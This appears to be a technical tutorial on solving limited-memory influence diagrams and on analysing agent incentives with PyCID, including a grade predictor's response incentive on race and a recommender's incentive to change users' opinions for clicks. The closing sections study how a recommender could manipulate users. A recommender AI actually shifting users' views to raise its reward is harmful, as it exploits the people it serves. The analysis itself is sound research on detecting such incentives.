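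A program gets the smallest tables only if it removes the variables in a good order. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) gives an example with six two-valued variables. If a program removes each variable only after removing everything downstream of it, it creates a table with 16 entries, while another order never needs more than 4. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so programs use rules of thumb, such as next removing the variable whose removal adds the fewest links.

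### Improving one rule at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson's method for limited-memory diagrams is called single policy updating, because they use "policy" for the rule of a single decision. It works as follows:

1. Give every decision a starting rule, normally one that chooses at random.
2. Pick one decision and remove its rule, leaving the others in place.
3. For each observation and each option at that decision, add up probability times utility over all the outcomes that contain both.
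4. Make the option with the largest sum the new rule for that observation.
5. Go on to the next decision, and stop when a full round no longer raises the expected utility.

The program does step 3 on a junction tree. The tree does not have to follow the order of observations and decisions, so the program can use the one with the smallest tables. After the first update, it can also reuse most of its earlier calculations, passing new tables only along the path between one decision's clique and the next.

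On the pig farm without files, the random starting policy is worth 644. The program updates the third month first. With random treatment, about 26 per cent of pigs are ill by then. A positive test raises the probability of illness to 74 per cent, and a negative test lowers it to 7 per cent. Injection is worthwhile above one in seven, or about 14 per cent, so the new rule is to inject after a positive test, which raises the value to 667. The program finds the same rule for the second month, which raises the value to 690. The margin is narrow, because a positive test makes illness 67 per cent likely and injection is worthwhile only above 64 per cent. In the first month the best rule is never to inject, which raises the value to 727. A second round changes nothing, so the program stops.

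The method always ends, because an update never lowers the expected utility and there are finitely many deterministic rules. No change to a *single* rule can improve the final policy. This makes the policy a Nash equilibrium between decisions that all share the same utility, but it need not be the best policy. For the pig farm, Lauritzen and Nilsson checked the alternatives and found that it is the best.

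### When the result is the best policy

For some diagrams, the graph alone guarantees that single policy updating finds the best policy. The guarantee depends on decisions whose best rule is the same whatever rules the other decisions follow. Lauritzen and Nilsson call such a decision extremal and identify it by d-separation. Given the decision and what the agent observes when making it, the other decisions and their observations must provide no further information about the downstream utilities.

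The program optimises an extremal decision, turns it into a chance node that follows its new rule, and looks for another extremal decision in the resulting diagram. If it can repeat this until no decisions remain, the diagram is *soluble*. Every diagram with perfect recall is soluble, and the program can solve it by starting from the last decision.

The random starting rule matters because, if the program started from a rule that never injects, situations that follow an injection would have probability zero, and every option in them would seem equally good. A later change to the earlier rule could then make those situations occur, with a poor option already chosen for them. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that Zhang and colleagues overlooked this in the method they published in 1994.

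Some arrows into decisions carry no useful information, and deleting them can make an insoluble diagram soluble. Deleting them in any order gives the same smallest diagram. This also helps with ordinary influence diagrams, since Nilsson notes that any of them can be represented as a limited-memory one by drawing every remembered fact as an arrow. In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams Using LIMIDs*, Nilsson and Lauritzen convert an ordinary diagram this way, keep only the requisite observations, and report that this can save considerable time and memory.

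The pig farm without files is not soluble even after such deletions, but Lauritzen and Nilsson can still calculate an upper limit on how far the program's policy falls short of the best one. They add arrows from the previous month's true health, test and decision, which let the breeder see more than he really could. The new diagram is soluble, and its best policy is worth 732 kroner. Extra information cannot make the best policy worse, so no policy in the original diagram can be worth more than 732 kroner, and the program's policy, worth 727, is at most 5 kroner short of the best. The same check works on diagrams too large to try every policy, as long as the added arrows don't make the tables too big.

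### Three fire crews

Mauá and colleagues show how the method can fail on a tiny problem. A fire station has three units, and each unit sent reduces the payoff by 1. If all three go, they put out the fire, which is worth 3.5. If fewer go, they fail and gain nothing. Sending all three is worth 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, and sending none is worth 0.

Single policy updating starts by treating each unit's decision as a coin toss. When it considers the first unit, the other two both go with probability 1/4. Sending the first unit therefore adds 3.5 × 1/4 = 0.875 and subtracts 1, so the new rule is to keep it at the station. With one unit staying, the others can achieve nothing, and the program keeps them at the station too. It ends with a value of 0, which no change to a single rule can improve. To reach 0.5, the program would have to change all three rules at once.

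This example was designed to make single policy updating fail, so Mauá and colleagues also tested it on random problems in which decisions follow one another in a chain. In most of them, it lost less than 10 per cent of the best value. With ten decisions and 20 values per variable, it lost at least 10 per cent in a quarter of the diagrams. In a few of the chains they tried, it lost as much as 70 per cent. The chains were artificial, with randomly drawn probabilities, so the percentages may not carry over to a real application. The results still show that the loss can be large without any sign of it in the program's output.

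Users of commercial software face the same risk. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report that Hugin uses single policy updating by default, which is not guaranteed to find the best policy in some limited-memory diagrams. GeNIe's default algorithm avoids this problem by assuming perfect recall, but it again requires the large tables.

### The pig farm in pyAgrum

The Python library pyAgrum uses one class, `InfluenceDiagram`, for ordinary and limited-memory diagrams. The user decides between them only when solving. In the library's shorthand, an asterisk marks a decision and a dollar sign a utility:

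```python
import pyagrum as gum

pigs = gum.fastID(
    "h1->t1->*d1->$u1;h1->h2;*d1->h2;"
    "h2->t2->*d2->$u2;h2->h3;*d2->h3;"
    "h3->t3->*d3->$u3;h3->h4;*d3->h4;h4->$u4")

# fill in the probability and utility tables here

solver = gum.ShaferShenoyLIMIDInference(pigs)
solver.addNoForgettingAssumption(["d1", "d2", "d3"])
solver.makeInference()
print(solver.MEU())
print(solver.optimalDecision("d3"))
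```

According to pyAgrum's *Inference for Influence Diagram*, the solver treats every model as a limited-memory diagram by default. The arrows above describe a breeder who keeps no records. The line with `addNoForgettingAssumption` specifies the order of the decisions and adds the assumption that he remembers everything from one to the next, so the user doesn't have to draw the extra arrows. With the tables filled in, `MEU` should return an expected utility of about 729, and `optimalDecision` returns the rule for the third month as a table.

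Omitting that line by mistake gives the solution for a breeder who keeps no records. The method `hasNoForgettingAssumption` reports which of the two problems the solver is solving.

Another method, `isSolvable`, checks whether the solver can handle the diagram. This is presumably Lauritzen and Nilsson's test for solubility, in which case the pig farm without files should fail it. `reducedLIMID` returns the smaller diagram that the solver works on, so the user can see which observations it discarded.

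### How hard limited memory makes the problem

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

De Campos and Ji showed in 2008 that finding the best expected utility in a limited-memory diagram is NP-hard even if the treewidth stays below a fixed bound. Mauá and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard even if the diagram has treewidth two, no variable has more than three values, and there are no loops when the directions of the arrows are ignored. Under these restrictions, deciding whether some policy has an expected utility above a given amount is still NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed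 policy can be checked quickly. Their proof uses a diagram of this kind to represent the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

Mauá and colleagues show that finding a policy guaranteed to be worth, say, half as much as the best is also intractable if variables may have any number of values. Let θ be the number of probabilities and utilities in the model. Unless every problem in that large family has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a policy within any factor smaller than 2 to the power of θ of the best, even on loop-free diagrams of bounded treewidth. Since θ is in the dozens even for small models, the best possible guarantee would be useless.

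However, if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, a fast method can come within any chosen factor of the best solution. An earlier version of the work, *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2011), calls this a fully polynomial scheme, meaning that the running time also grows moderately as the user asks for more accuracy.

These results all concern the worst case, and none of them applies to soluble diagrams. The computation needed to solve a soluble diagram exactly is exponential only in the treewidth. The simplest way to make a diagram soluble is to assume perfect recall, but that assumption also made the treewidth of the pig farm diagram grow with every visit.

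### Replacing the file with a probability

A breeder who keeps a file on each pig could replace it with one number, the probability that the pig is ill, and update that number after every test and injection without doing any worse. In month three, the 32 possible histories matter only for what they imply about the pig's current health, which this probability captures. The best policy with files is never to inject in the first month, to inject in the second if the probability is above six in seven, and to inject in the third if it is above one in seven.

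Methods for partially observable Markov decision processes work in this way. In these processes, a hidden state changes step by step while the agent sees only imperfect signs of it. The pig farm is an example. *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams and finite-horizon partially observable decision processes* (Hansen, 2021) reports that such methods far outperform influence-diagram solvers when a problem that both can represent has more than a few decisions.

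Hansen's algorithm combines the two approaches. Ordinary variable elimination must remove all the hidden variables before any observed one, which leaves large tables over everything the agent has seen. His version can remove decisions and observations earlier by keeping the best choice as a function of the probabilities of the hidden variables. It can also use histories for one part of a problem and probabilities for another, which helps when a payoff depends on something that happened much earlier. He says the freer order often greatly reduces the time and memory needed. The advantage should be greatest for diagrams that repeat the same structure at each step, as the pig farm does.

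### Exact solvers for limited memory

Mauá and colleagues' algorithm, multiple policy updating, avoids the firefighters' trap by keeping several partial solutions. It removes variables one at a time, as in ordinary variable elimination, but stores a set of tables, one for each combination of choices it hasn't ruled out. It rules out a combination only if another is at least as good whatever happens in the rest of the diagram.

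In the fire crew example, suppose the program has processed the first two units. Sending both gives a value so far of 1.5 if the third unit joins them and −2 if it doesn't. Sending only one gives −1 in either case, and sending neither gives 0. The program can discard the plans that send exactly one, because sending neither is always better. It must keep the plan that sends both, although this could still turn out worst. When it adds the third unit, it finds the best value, 0.5.

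In the worst case the algorithm can't discard any combinations, and the sets grow exponentially with the number of decisions, but in practice it discards many. It solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ policies, and was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier exact method by de Campos and Ji. Single policy updating sometimes did badly on the chains of up to 50 decisions, but this algorithm found the best policy for each of them in under three seconds.

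Other researchers rewrite the diagram as a mixed-integer linear program and solve it with general-purpose optimisation software such as Gurobi. The solver maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In Decision Programming, which Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira published in 2022, one set of variables records which option the policy chooses in each situation. A second set has one variable for each complete combination of events and decisions, equal to 1 if the policy allows that combination and 0 if not. The pig farm without files has ten two-valued nodes, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these variables, plus 12 for the decision rules.

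Terho and colleagues reduce this number. Whether a policy allows a combination depends only on the decisions and on what the agent observes when making them, so combinations that differ only in hidden variables can share one variable. Their program averages over the hidden variables in advance. For the pig farm, only the three tests and three decisions remain, so the program needs 2⁶ = 64 variables instead of 1,024.

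They compared their formulation with Decision Programming and with a junction-tree formulation by Parmentier and colleagues (2020), which grows with the treewidth. The test problems were turbine maintenance, a version of the wildcatter's problem with several tests to choose from, and lake restoration. Each entry below is the average time for 50 random versions of a problem, with a limit of one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. Where a formulation solved only some of the 50, the average covers only the ones it solved.

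| Problem | Terho and colleagues | Junction trees | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 values per chance node | 2.6 s | 42 s | none solved |
| Turbine, 4 values | 49 s | 758 s (10 solved) | none solved |
| Turbine, 6 values | 1,111 s | none solved | none solved |
| Wildcatter, 6 tests | 10 s | 804 s | 1,878 s |
| Wildcatter, 7 tests | 107 s | none solved | none solved |
| Lake, 5 values | 0.1 s | 8 s | 3,079 s (1 solved) |
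| Lake, 9 values | 1.1 s | 3,080 s (37 solved) | none solved |

In the lake problem, unlike the others, the program maximises the average payoff over the worst 20 per cent of outcomes, a common measure of risk. The older algorithms can generally maximise only expected utility. Integer programs can also include a budget or a limit on the probability of a bad event. A user who adds such conditions has to be careful about simplifying the diagram first, because an observation that doesn't help maximise expected utility may help limit risk.

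Part of the advantage in the table comes from the time the programs take to set up the problem. With the junction-tree formulation, the wildcatter problem with six tests took 804 seconds, of which Gurobi needed only 8. The rest went into constructing the model, which better code might speed up. In the turbine problem with four values, Gurobi took 514 of the 758 seconds, so there the formulation itself is slower. Terho and colleagues designed their method for problems without a repeating structure, and most of their test problems are of that kind. They report that junction trees do very well on repeating problems such as the pig farm, and are also faster for the wildcatter if he can see the result of each test before choosing the next.

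The new formulation still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed variables. With eight tests, the wildcatter could see any of 65,536 sets of results before he decides whether to drill. The integer program then has over 30 million variables and no longer fits in the 16 gigabytes.

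## A grade predictor in PyCID

The programs described so far need every probability and utility to find the best policy. A university that plans to predict applicants' grades with machine learning might want to know, before training, whether rewarding the predictor for accuracy alone would lead it to treat applicants differently by race or gender. PyCID can answer some design questions like this from the graph alone, and it can also solve a model once the user supplies the probabilities and utilities.

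Researchers at the University of Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Toronto built PyCID and released the first version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, in March 2021. Two Python packages for influence diagrams already existed, pyAgrum and PySMILE, both wrappers around C++ libraries. Fox and colleagues complain that these were hard to install and that maintaining them meant working in more than one programming language. Neither package supported causal diagrams or diagrams with several agents. The lack of support was the more serious problem, because easier installation would not have helped anyone study incentives or games.

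### How the library is built

PyCID relies on two other Python libraries, pgmpy for Bayesian networks and NetworkX for graphs. It can leave the probability calculations to pgmpy because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, an influence model becomes a Bayesian network once every decision has a rule. The main classes form a chain, in which each one has all the functions of the class it builds on and adds some of its own:

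| Class | Builds on | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| `CausalBayesianNetwork` | pgmpy's `BayesianModel` | Interventions, expected values, drawing |
| `MACIDBase` | `CausalBayesianNetwork` | Decisions, utilities, optimal decision rules, tests on the graph |
| `CID` | `MACIDBase` | Optimal policies for one agent |
| `MACID` | `MACIDBase` | Equilibria for several agents |

A separate module holds the functions that find incentives. Other modules contain ready-made examples and a generator of random diagrams, which researchers can use to look for counterexamples to a conjecture.

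Users can also enter an ordinary influence diagram, whose arrows need not be causal, as a `CID`. Fox and colleagues say that users who do this should not use the functions that involve interventions. Users have to remember this themselves, because PyCID does not distinguish between the two kinds of diagram.

### The smallest version

The simplest grade predictor has three nodes. `A` is the information in the application, `P` is the predicted grade and `Ac` is the accuracy of the prediction. In the syntax of current versions, the whole model takes a few lines:

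```python
import pycid

arrows = [("A", "P"), ("A", "Ac"), ("P", "Ac")]
cid = pycid.CID(arrows, decisions=["P"], utilities=["Ac"])
cid.add_cpds(
    P=[0, 1],
    A=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    Ac=lambda A, P: int(A == P),
)

solution = cid.solve()
cid.add_cpds(solution["P"])
print(cid.expected_utility({}))
```

The first list contains the arrows. Any node that the user doesn't name as a decision or a utility becomes a chance node. The next block adds the numbers, where 0 means a weak application or a low grade and 1 means a strong application or a high grade. Weak and strong applications are equally common. For `P`, the user lists only the options, because the program has to find the rule for choosing among them. The last function gives a score of 1 if the prediction matches the application and 0 if it doesn't, so this toy model assumes that the application perfectly predicts the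 grade.

PyCID converts each function into a probability table before it does any calculation. Writing a function saves typing, but the table still grows with every parent, and every variable must have a finite number of values.

The `solve` method returns the best decision rule, with one line for each thing the predictor may observe. Here it predicts 0 when `A` is 0 and 1 when `A` is 1. The next line of code puts this rule into the model, and the last line prints the expected utility, which is 1. Comparing the four deterministic rules by hand confirms this result. Copying the application is always right, the two rules that predict the same grade for everyone are right half the time, and predicting the opposite of the application is never right.

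The function `expected_utility` also accepts observations, which PyCID calls the context, and interventions. With the best rule in place, entering `P = 1` as an observation gives an expected utility of 1, because the model predicts a high grade only for strong applications. Entering `P = 1` as an intervention gives 0.5. This represents a university forcing the model to predict a high grade for everyone, which doesn't improve the applications.

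Fox and colleagues then use the same graph to show other ways of entering probabilities. They make 80 per cent of applications strong and let `Ac` copy the value of `P` with probability 0.7. The syntax is correct, but the new probabilities change what the model means. The score no longer depends on the application, so the best rule is to predict a high grade for everyone, which gives an expected utility of 0.7. `Ac` is still labelled "accuracy" and still has an arrow from the application. PyCID accepts the model because a function may give the same result for every value of a parent, and a user would not notice the problem from the drawing or the expected utility.

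### How `solve` searches

When there are several decisions, a program can work backwards and optimise one decision at a time, or it can list all the policies and compare them. Fox and colleagues do not say which method `solve` uses, but the grade predictor has only one decision, so the answer is the same either way.

For larger models, the method affects both speed and correctness. Working backwards is safe if the agent has what the paper calls *sufficient recall*. An agent has sufficient recall if its own decisions form no cycle in the relevance graph, which shows for each decision which other decision rules the agent must know to optimise it. A program can then optimise the decisions one at a time, using the rules it has already found. Perfect recall guarantees sufficient recall, but an agent that forgets may also have it. If there is a cycle, a program that optimises each rule separately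 can miss the best policy, as happened with the three fire crews.

If a solver's method is unclear, running it on two models from the previous section would help show how it works. The fire crew model has only eight policies, and the best has a value of 0.5. A solver that returns 0 has improved the rules one at a time and stopped at a policy that is not the best. The pig farm model with files has about 4.4 trillion policies, so a solver that finishes it in a reasonable time cannot be listing them all.

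### Adding race and gender

A longer version of the example, which Everitt and colleagues devised, has seven nodes. The university wants to admit the brightest students without treating applicants differently by race or gender. Its model takes each applicant's gender and high school as inputs, but not their race. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, but gender does not. The high school affects the quality of the applicant's education, which affects their grade at university.

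```python
cid = pycid.CID(
    [("R", "HS"), ("HS", "E"), ("E", "Gr"), ("Gr", "Ac"),
     ("HS", "P"), ("Ge", "P"), ("P", "Ac")],
    decisions=["P"],
    utilities=["Ac"],
)
print(pycid.admits_voi_list(cid, "P"))
print(pycid.admits_ri_list(cid, "P"))
```

The last two lines list the variables that admit value of information and those that admit a response incentive. PyCID has similar functions for value of control and instrumental control incentives, which both concern influence. All four functions use graphical criteria for diagrams with a single decision, so they need no numbers.

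The criteria for information and response both depend on which observations are requisite. An observation is requisite if it is not d-separated from the utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. In this diagram, the only such utility is accuracy, and the observations are high school and gender.

To test whether high school is requisite, we treat gender and the prediction as known. The path from high school through education and grade to accuracy is a chain with no known nodes in the middle, so the path is open and high school is requisite.

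To test gender, we treat high school and the prediction as known. There are two paths from gender to accuracy:

- *Gender → prediction → accuracy.* The prediction is the middle of a chain. It is known, so it blocks the path.
- *Gender → prediction ← high school → education → grade → accuracy.* Here the prediction is a collider, so knowing it opens the path at that point. But high school is the middle of a fork, and knowing it blocks the path again.

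Gender is therefore not requisite. The second path represents what somebody who knows an applicant's gender and the model's prediction might work out about the high school, but this is no help if they already know the school.

### What the predictor would gain from knowing

The value of information is the difference that an observation makes to the best expected utility, as with the traveller's forecast:

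VoI(X) = (best expected utility with the arrow X → D) − (best expected utility without it)

All the other arrows stay in place. The variable must not be downstream of the decision, because the agent cannot observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

The graphical criterion uses the same comparison. We add the arrow from the variable to the decision, if the diagram doesn't already have it, and test whether the observation is requisite. High school passes and gender fails, as before. Education and grade also pass, because each has an open path to accuracy that doesn't go through high school. Race fails because its only connection to grades runs through high school, which is already an input to the model.

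To find out how much each variable is worth, we have to choose some numbers:

```python
cid.add_cpds(
    R=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),
    Ge=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),
    HS=lambda R: pycid.noisy_copy(R, probability=0.7, domain=[0, 1]),
    E=lambda HS: pycid.noisy_copy(HS, probability=0.8, domain=[0, 1]),
    Gr=lambda E: pycid.noisy_copy(E, probability=0.9, domain=[0, 1]),
    P=[0, 1],
    Ac=lambda Gr, P: int(Gr == P),
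)
```

These figures are invented. The two racial groups are of equal size, and 70 per cent of one attends a strong high school, compared with 30 per cent of the other. Education matches the quality of the school with probability 0.8, and the grade matches the education with probability 0.9.

The grade then matches the school with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, because they match when the quality of education matches both or neither. The best rule is to predict a high grade for applicants from strong schools and a low grade for the others, which is right 74 per cent of the time. Without seeing the school, the model could be right at most 50 per cent of the time, so the school is worth 0.24. If the model could also see the quality of each applicant's education, it would be right 90 per cent of the time, so education is worth 0.16. Seeing the grade itself would be worth 0.26. Race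 and gender are worth nothing, which follows from the graph whatever the numbers are. PyCID also has a function that computes these values.

### What the predictor has reason to respond to

A model can be unfair to a group without seeing which group an applicant belongs to. *Response incentives* cover this case. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if it benefits from making its decision depend causally on that variable, either directly or through something else it observes.

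The criterion uses the *requisite graph*, which is the diagram without the arrows into the decision from observations that are not requisite. The diagram admits a response incentive on a variable if the requisite graph has a path that follows the arrows from that variable to the decision.

For the grade predictor, we delete the arrow from gender to the prediction. High school still has an arrow to the prediction, and race reaches it through high school, so both admit a response incentive. Gender no longer has a path to the prediction. The deletion matters because the model can respond to gender, as the path in the original diagram shows, but gains nothing by doing so. Education and grade have no path to the prediction in either graph.

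| Variable | Does the model see it? | Can have value of information | Can have a response incentive | Value with the figures above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Gender | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.24 |
| Education | No | Yes | No | 0.16 |
| Grade | No | Yes | No | 0.26 |

Knowing an applicant's education would improve the model's predictions, but the model has no way to respond to education. Knowing the applicant's race would not improve the predictions, yet the best ones still depend on race. Testing only whether race is useful information would therefore have missed the problem.

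### The link to fairness

A decision about someone is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as their race, would have changed the decision. Kusner and colleagues introduced this standard in 2017. If a model has a response incentive on race, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, so training the model to be more accurate will not remove the unfairness.

With the invented figures, the best rule follows the school exactly, so an applicant's prediction changes whenever a change of race would have changed their school. The probabilities alone don't determine how many applicants this affects. It could be as few as 40 per cent, the difference between 70 and 30, if everyone who would attend a strong school as a member of the less favoured group would also attend one as a member of the other group. It could also be every applicant, if a change of race would always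 have changed the kind of school they attended. Finding the actual share requires a *structural causal model*, which makes each variable an exact function of its parents and some random noise. In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed support for such models, and for measuring the size of response incentives, as future work.

The graphical criterion also cannot confirm that a particular university has a problem. Even if applicants of all races had the same chance of attending a strong school, the modeller could draw the arrow from race to high school, and PyCID would report a possible response incentive. A careful modeller would leave that arrow out, but would need to know facts about schools that are not in the software.

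Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign, which is to stop showing the model the applicant's high school. In PyCID this takes one line:

```python
cid.remove_edge("HS", "P")
```

Gender is now the only observation, and it is still not requisite. Its arrow disappears from the requisite graph, and no variable admits a response incentive any more.

With the invented figures, this lowers the model's accuracy from 74 per cent to 50, no better than chance. The university could not recover the lost accuracy with an entrance exam that measures education. Race affects high school, which affects education, which would affect the exam result, creating another path from race to the prediction. The university would need an input that helps to predict grades but does not depend on race, such as a talent unrelated to schooling, and this diagram has no such input.

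Removing the school also changes which other information is useful. Race has no value to a model that receives the school, but without the school it helps to predict which school the applicant attended, and a model that received race would be right 59.6 per cent of the time instead of 50. The same goes for anything that race affects. For example, if the university adds the applicant's postcode, and race affects where people live but the postcode has no effect on grades, the postcode is not requisite and raises no concern while the model receives the school. Once the school is removed, the postcode becomes requisite and the response incentive on race returns through it. The university would therefore have to run the test again each time it changed the inputs.

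The absence of a response incentive also doesn't guarantee that the model is fair. It means that at least one optimal policy doesn't respond to the variable, but other optimal policies may. In the redesigned model with the invented figures, high and low grades are equally common and gender is the model's only input. Predicting high grades for all women and low grades for all men is right half the time, which is as good as any other rule, so this policy is optimal even though it is plainly discriminatory. It would no longer be optimal if high grades were slightly more common than low ones, but it is safer to delete the arrow from gender to the prediction as well, because then no policy can depend on gender, and the model loses no accuracy.

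### The state of the code

Some of the code printed in the paper, which describes PyCID 0.2.6, no longer runs. In the paper's version of the three-node model, the accuracy function begins `lambda a, p`, in lower case, although the nodes are called `A` and `P`. Since version 0.7, released in December 2021, the names must match exactly. According to *Recent Releases of pycid*, a page on the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms, the old convention had made models less intuitive to write and the library's own code more brittle. Version 0.8 replaced three methods for finding equilibria, including the one the paper uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with more general ones. To run the old code unchanged, users can install version 0.2.8, as the library's documentation suggests.

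Development then stopped or nearly stopped. In late 2026, Fox and colleagues' PyPI page still listed version 0.8.2, released on 19 September 2023, as the latest. As of August 2025, the repository had not changed since the day of that release, according to Ecosyste.ms. An automated check that month found no commits or activity on reported problems in the previous 90 days. The developers label the package alpha software, meaning an early version that may be incomplete or unstable.

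Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests*, which appears to date from mid-2024, lists a closed report of trouble installing the library on Ubuntu and a later, still open report about installing it with pip, Python's standard installation tool. A 2021 report that the generator of random diagrams sometimes hangs forever was also open. The generator draws random graphs until one meets the user's conditions, which can take very long when few graphs qualify. Fox and colleagues describe a setting that limits the number of attempts, and a low limit would be sensible. Requests for structural causal models and for measures of response incentives were also still open.

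PyCID's dependence on pgmpy is probably the greatest risk for a new user. An early release of PyCID required pgmpy 0.1.13 because later versions caused bugs. The release notes and the PyPI page don't list a newer version that is known to work with PyCID 0.8.2. The developers of pgmpy were still changing its code in August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, almost two years after the last change to PyCID. A proposal to build PyCID on a simpler pgmpy class was open in 2024.

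It is therefore best to install PyCID in its own environment, where an older version of pgmpy cannot interfere with other projects. According to the documentation, PyCID requires Python 3.8 or later. The developers uploaded version 0.8.2 using Python 3.9, so 3.9 is a reasonable first choice. A user can first run the repository's tests, which cover all the public methods, and then check that the three-node grade predictor still has an expected utility of 1.

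## A content recommender and the incentive to influence users

Everitt and colleagues' second example is a program that picks posts for a social media user. The grade predictor could only respond to applicants, but this recommender can also change its user. If its developers reward it for clicks, changing the user's opinions may bring more reward than learning what they are. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests, but not to use polarising content to make the user click more predictably.

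```python
import pycid

arrows = [("P", "C"), ("I", "C"), ("O", "I"),
          ("P", "I"), ("O", "M"), ("M", "P")]
cid = pycid.CID(arrows, decisions=["P"], utilities=["C"])
print(pycid.admits_voc_list(cid))
print(pycid.admits_ici_list(cid, "P"))
```

`O` stands for the user's original opinions, `M` for the recommender's model of them, `P` for the posts, `I` for the user's opinions after seeing the posts, and `C` for clicks. The recommender observes only `M`. The posts affect clicks directly, because users click on the posts they see, and indirectly, by changing users' opinions.

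The last two lines list the variables that admit value of control and those that admit an instrumental control incentive. Fox and colleagues report that the first list contains `O`, `M`, `I` and `C`, and the second contains `I`, `P` and `C`.

### What would be worth controlling

The value of control of a variable is the expected utility that an agent would gain if it could set the variable itself. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) repeats an older description of it, as the most that a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" for this power. In the same form as the value of information, it is

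VoC(X) = (best expected utility if the agent also chooses the rule for X) − (best expected utility if it does not)

The new rule for X may use only X's parents in the graph. For example, a recommender that controlled `M` could choose how the model depends on the user's original opinions, so it could make the model perfectly accurate.

A diagram with one decision admits positive value of control for a variable if the requisite graph has a path that follows the arrows from the variable to a utility node. The requisite graph leaves out arrows from observations that cannot help the decision. Here it is the same as the original graph, because the path from the only observation, `M`, back to `O` and then through `I` to `C` stays open when we treat the posts as known.

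| Variable | Path to clicks | Path from the posts | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `O` | O → I → C | none | yes | no |
| `M` | M → P → C | none | yes | no |
| `I` | I → C | P → I | yes | yes |
| `C` | is the utility | P → C | yes | yes |
| `P` | P → C | is the decision | not defined | yes |

Leaving out the useless arrows does make a difference in the grade predictor. Gender has a path to accuracy through the prediction, but the best predictions can be made without gender, so the predictor would gain nothing by controlling it.

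### What the recommender can reach

Value of control is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour because it can apply to things the agent cannot influence. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if it had no way to do so. They therefore defined a narrower incentive, limited to what the agent's decision can affect, which Everitt and colleagues later named the *instrumental control incentive*.

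A variable meets the criterion if it lies on a path that follows the arrows from the decision to a utility node. No such path leads from the posts to the original opinions or the model, so PyCID lists neither, although the recommender would gain from controlling either. PyCID does list the posts, because any path from `P` to `C` includes `P`. Everitt and colleagues mention only the influenced opinions and the clicks.

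This criterion doesn't need the requisite graph. The graph has no cycles and only one decision, so a path that leaves the decision can't return to it, and the arrows into the decision don't affect the result.

The formal definition uses a thought experiment. The recommender follows an optimal policy and shows certain posts. Suppose that the user's opinions now develop as though it had shown different posts, d, while the user still sees the actual ones. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some observation and some alternative d, every optimal policy satisfies

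E[utility, with X as it would be under d | observation] ≠ E[utility | observation]

This definition leaves out side effects. If posts changed opinions but opinions had no effect on clicks, the two sides would be equal.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the criterion is sound by noting that if no path runs from the decision through X to a utility, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility. Either way, swapping in the value of X from another decision leaves the expected utility unchanged, whatever the numbers are. Proving completeness requires finding numbers that produce the incentive whenever there is a path. An easy choice is to let each node on the path copy the one before it and to make the utility equal to the last value. An agent that chooses 1 then gets a utility of 1, but would get 0 if X took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0.

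The proof of completeness provides only one set of numbers, picked to produce the incentive. The numbers for an actual recommender may be very different.

### Three recommenders with the same graph

Suppose the recommender chooses between a calm feed and an angry one. Half of the users prefer calm posts and half prefer angry ones, and the model correctly identifies the preference of 80 per cent of each group. A calm feed changes nobody's taste, but an angry feed makes a user who prefers calm posts prefer angry ones with probability *s*. This change happens while the user is still viewing the feed, and the user clicks if the feed matches their taste after any change. These figures are invented.

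If the model indicates a calm user, a calm feed gets a click with probability 0.8. An angry feed gets a click from the 20 per cent of these users who are actually angry and from the calm users it makes angry, so its click probability is 0.2 + 0.8*s*. The angry feed is better when *s* is above 0.75. If the model indicates an angry user, the angry feed is always better.

| | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
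|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | follow the model | follow the model | angry feed for everyone |
| Probability of a click | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Users converted | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| Strength of the incentive on `I`, model indicates calm | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Strength of the incentive on `I`, model indicates angry | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Value of control of `I` | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The strength is the difference between the two sides of the definition. For example, with *s* = 0.9, the recommender shows an angry feed to a user modelled as calm and gets a click with probability 0.92. If the user's taste developed as though the feed were calm, only misjudged users would click, and the probability of a click would be 0.20. The strength is therefore 0.72.

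PyCID returns the same list for all three because they share a graph. When *s* = 0, the incentive on opinions has no strength. A modeller who knew that posts never change opinions would leave out the arrow from `P` to `I`, but a cautious one who didn't know would draw it.

With *s* = 0.5, the recommender has an incentive to influence users, but it chooses the same feeds as it would if it could not influence anyone. It still converts some users and benefits from doing so. Only the recommender with *s* = 0.9 picks a feed *because* the feed changes users. An instrumental control incentive therefore does not imply that the agent chose its action in order to influence users, and many people would reserve the word "manipulation" for the *s* = 0.9 case. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separately defines intention, which is meant to capture the outcomes for whose sake an agent chose its policy.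 But its graphical criteria are the same as those for an instrumental control incentive, so a graph without numbers cannot distinguish these cases under either definition.

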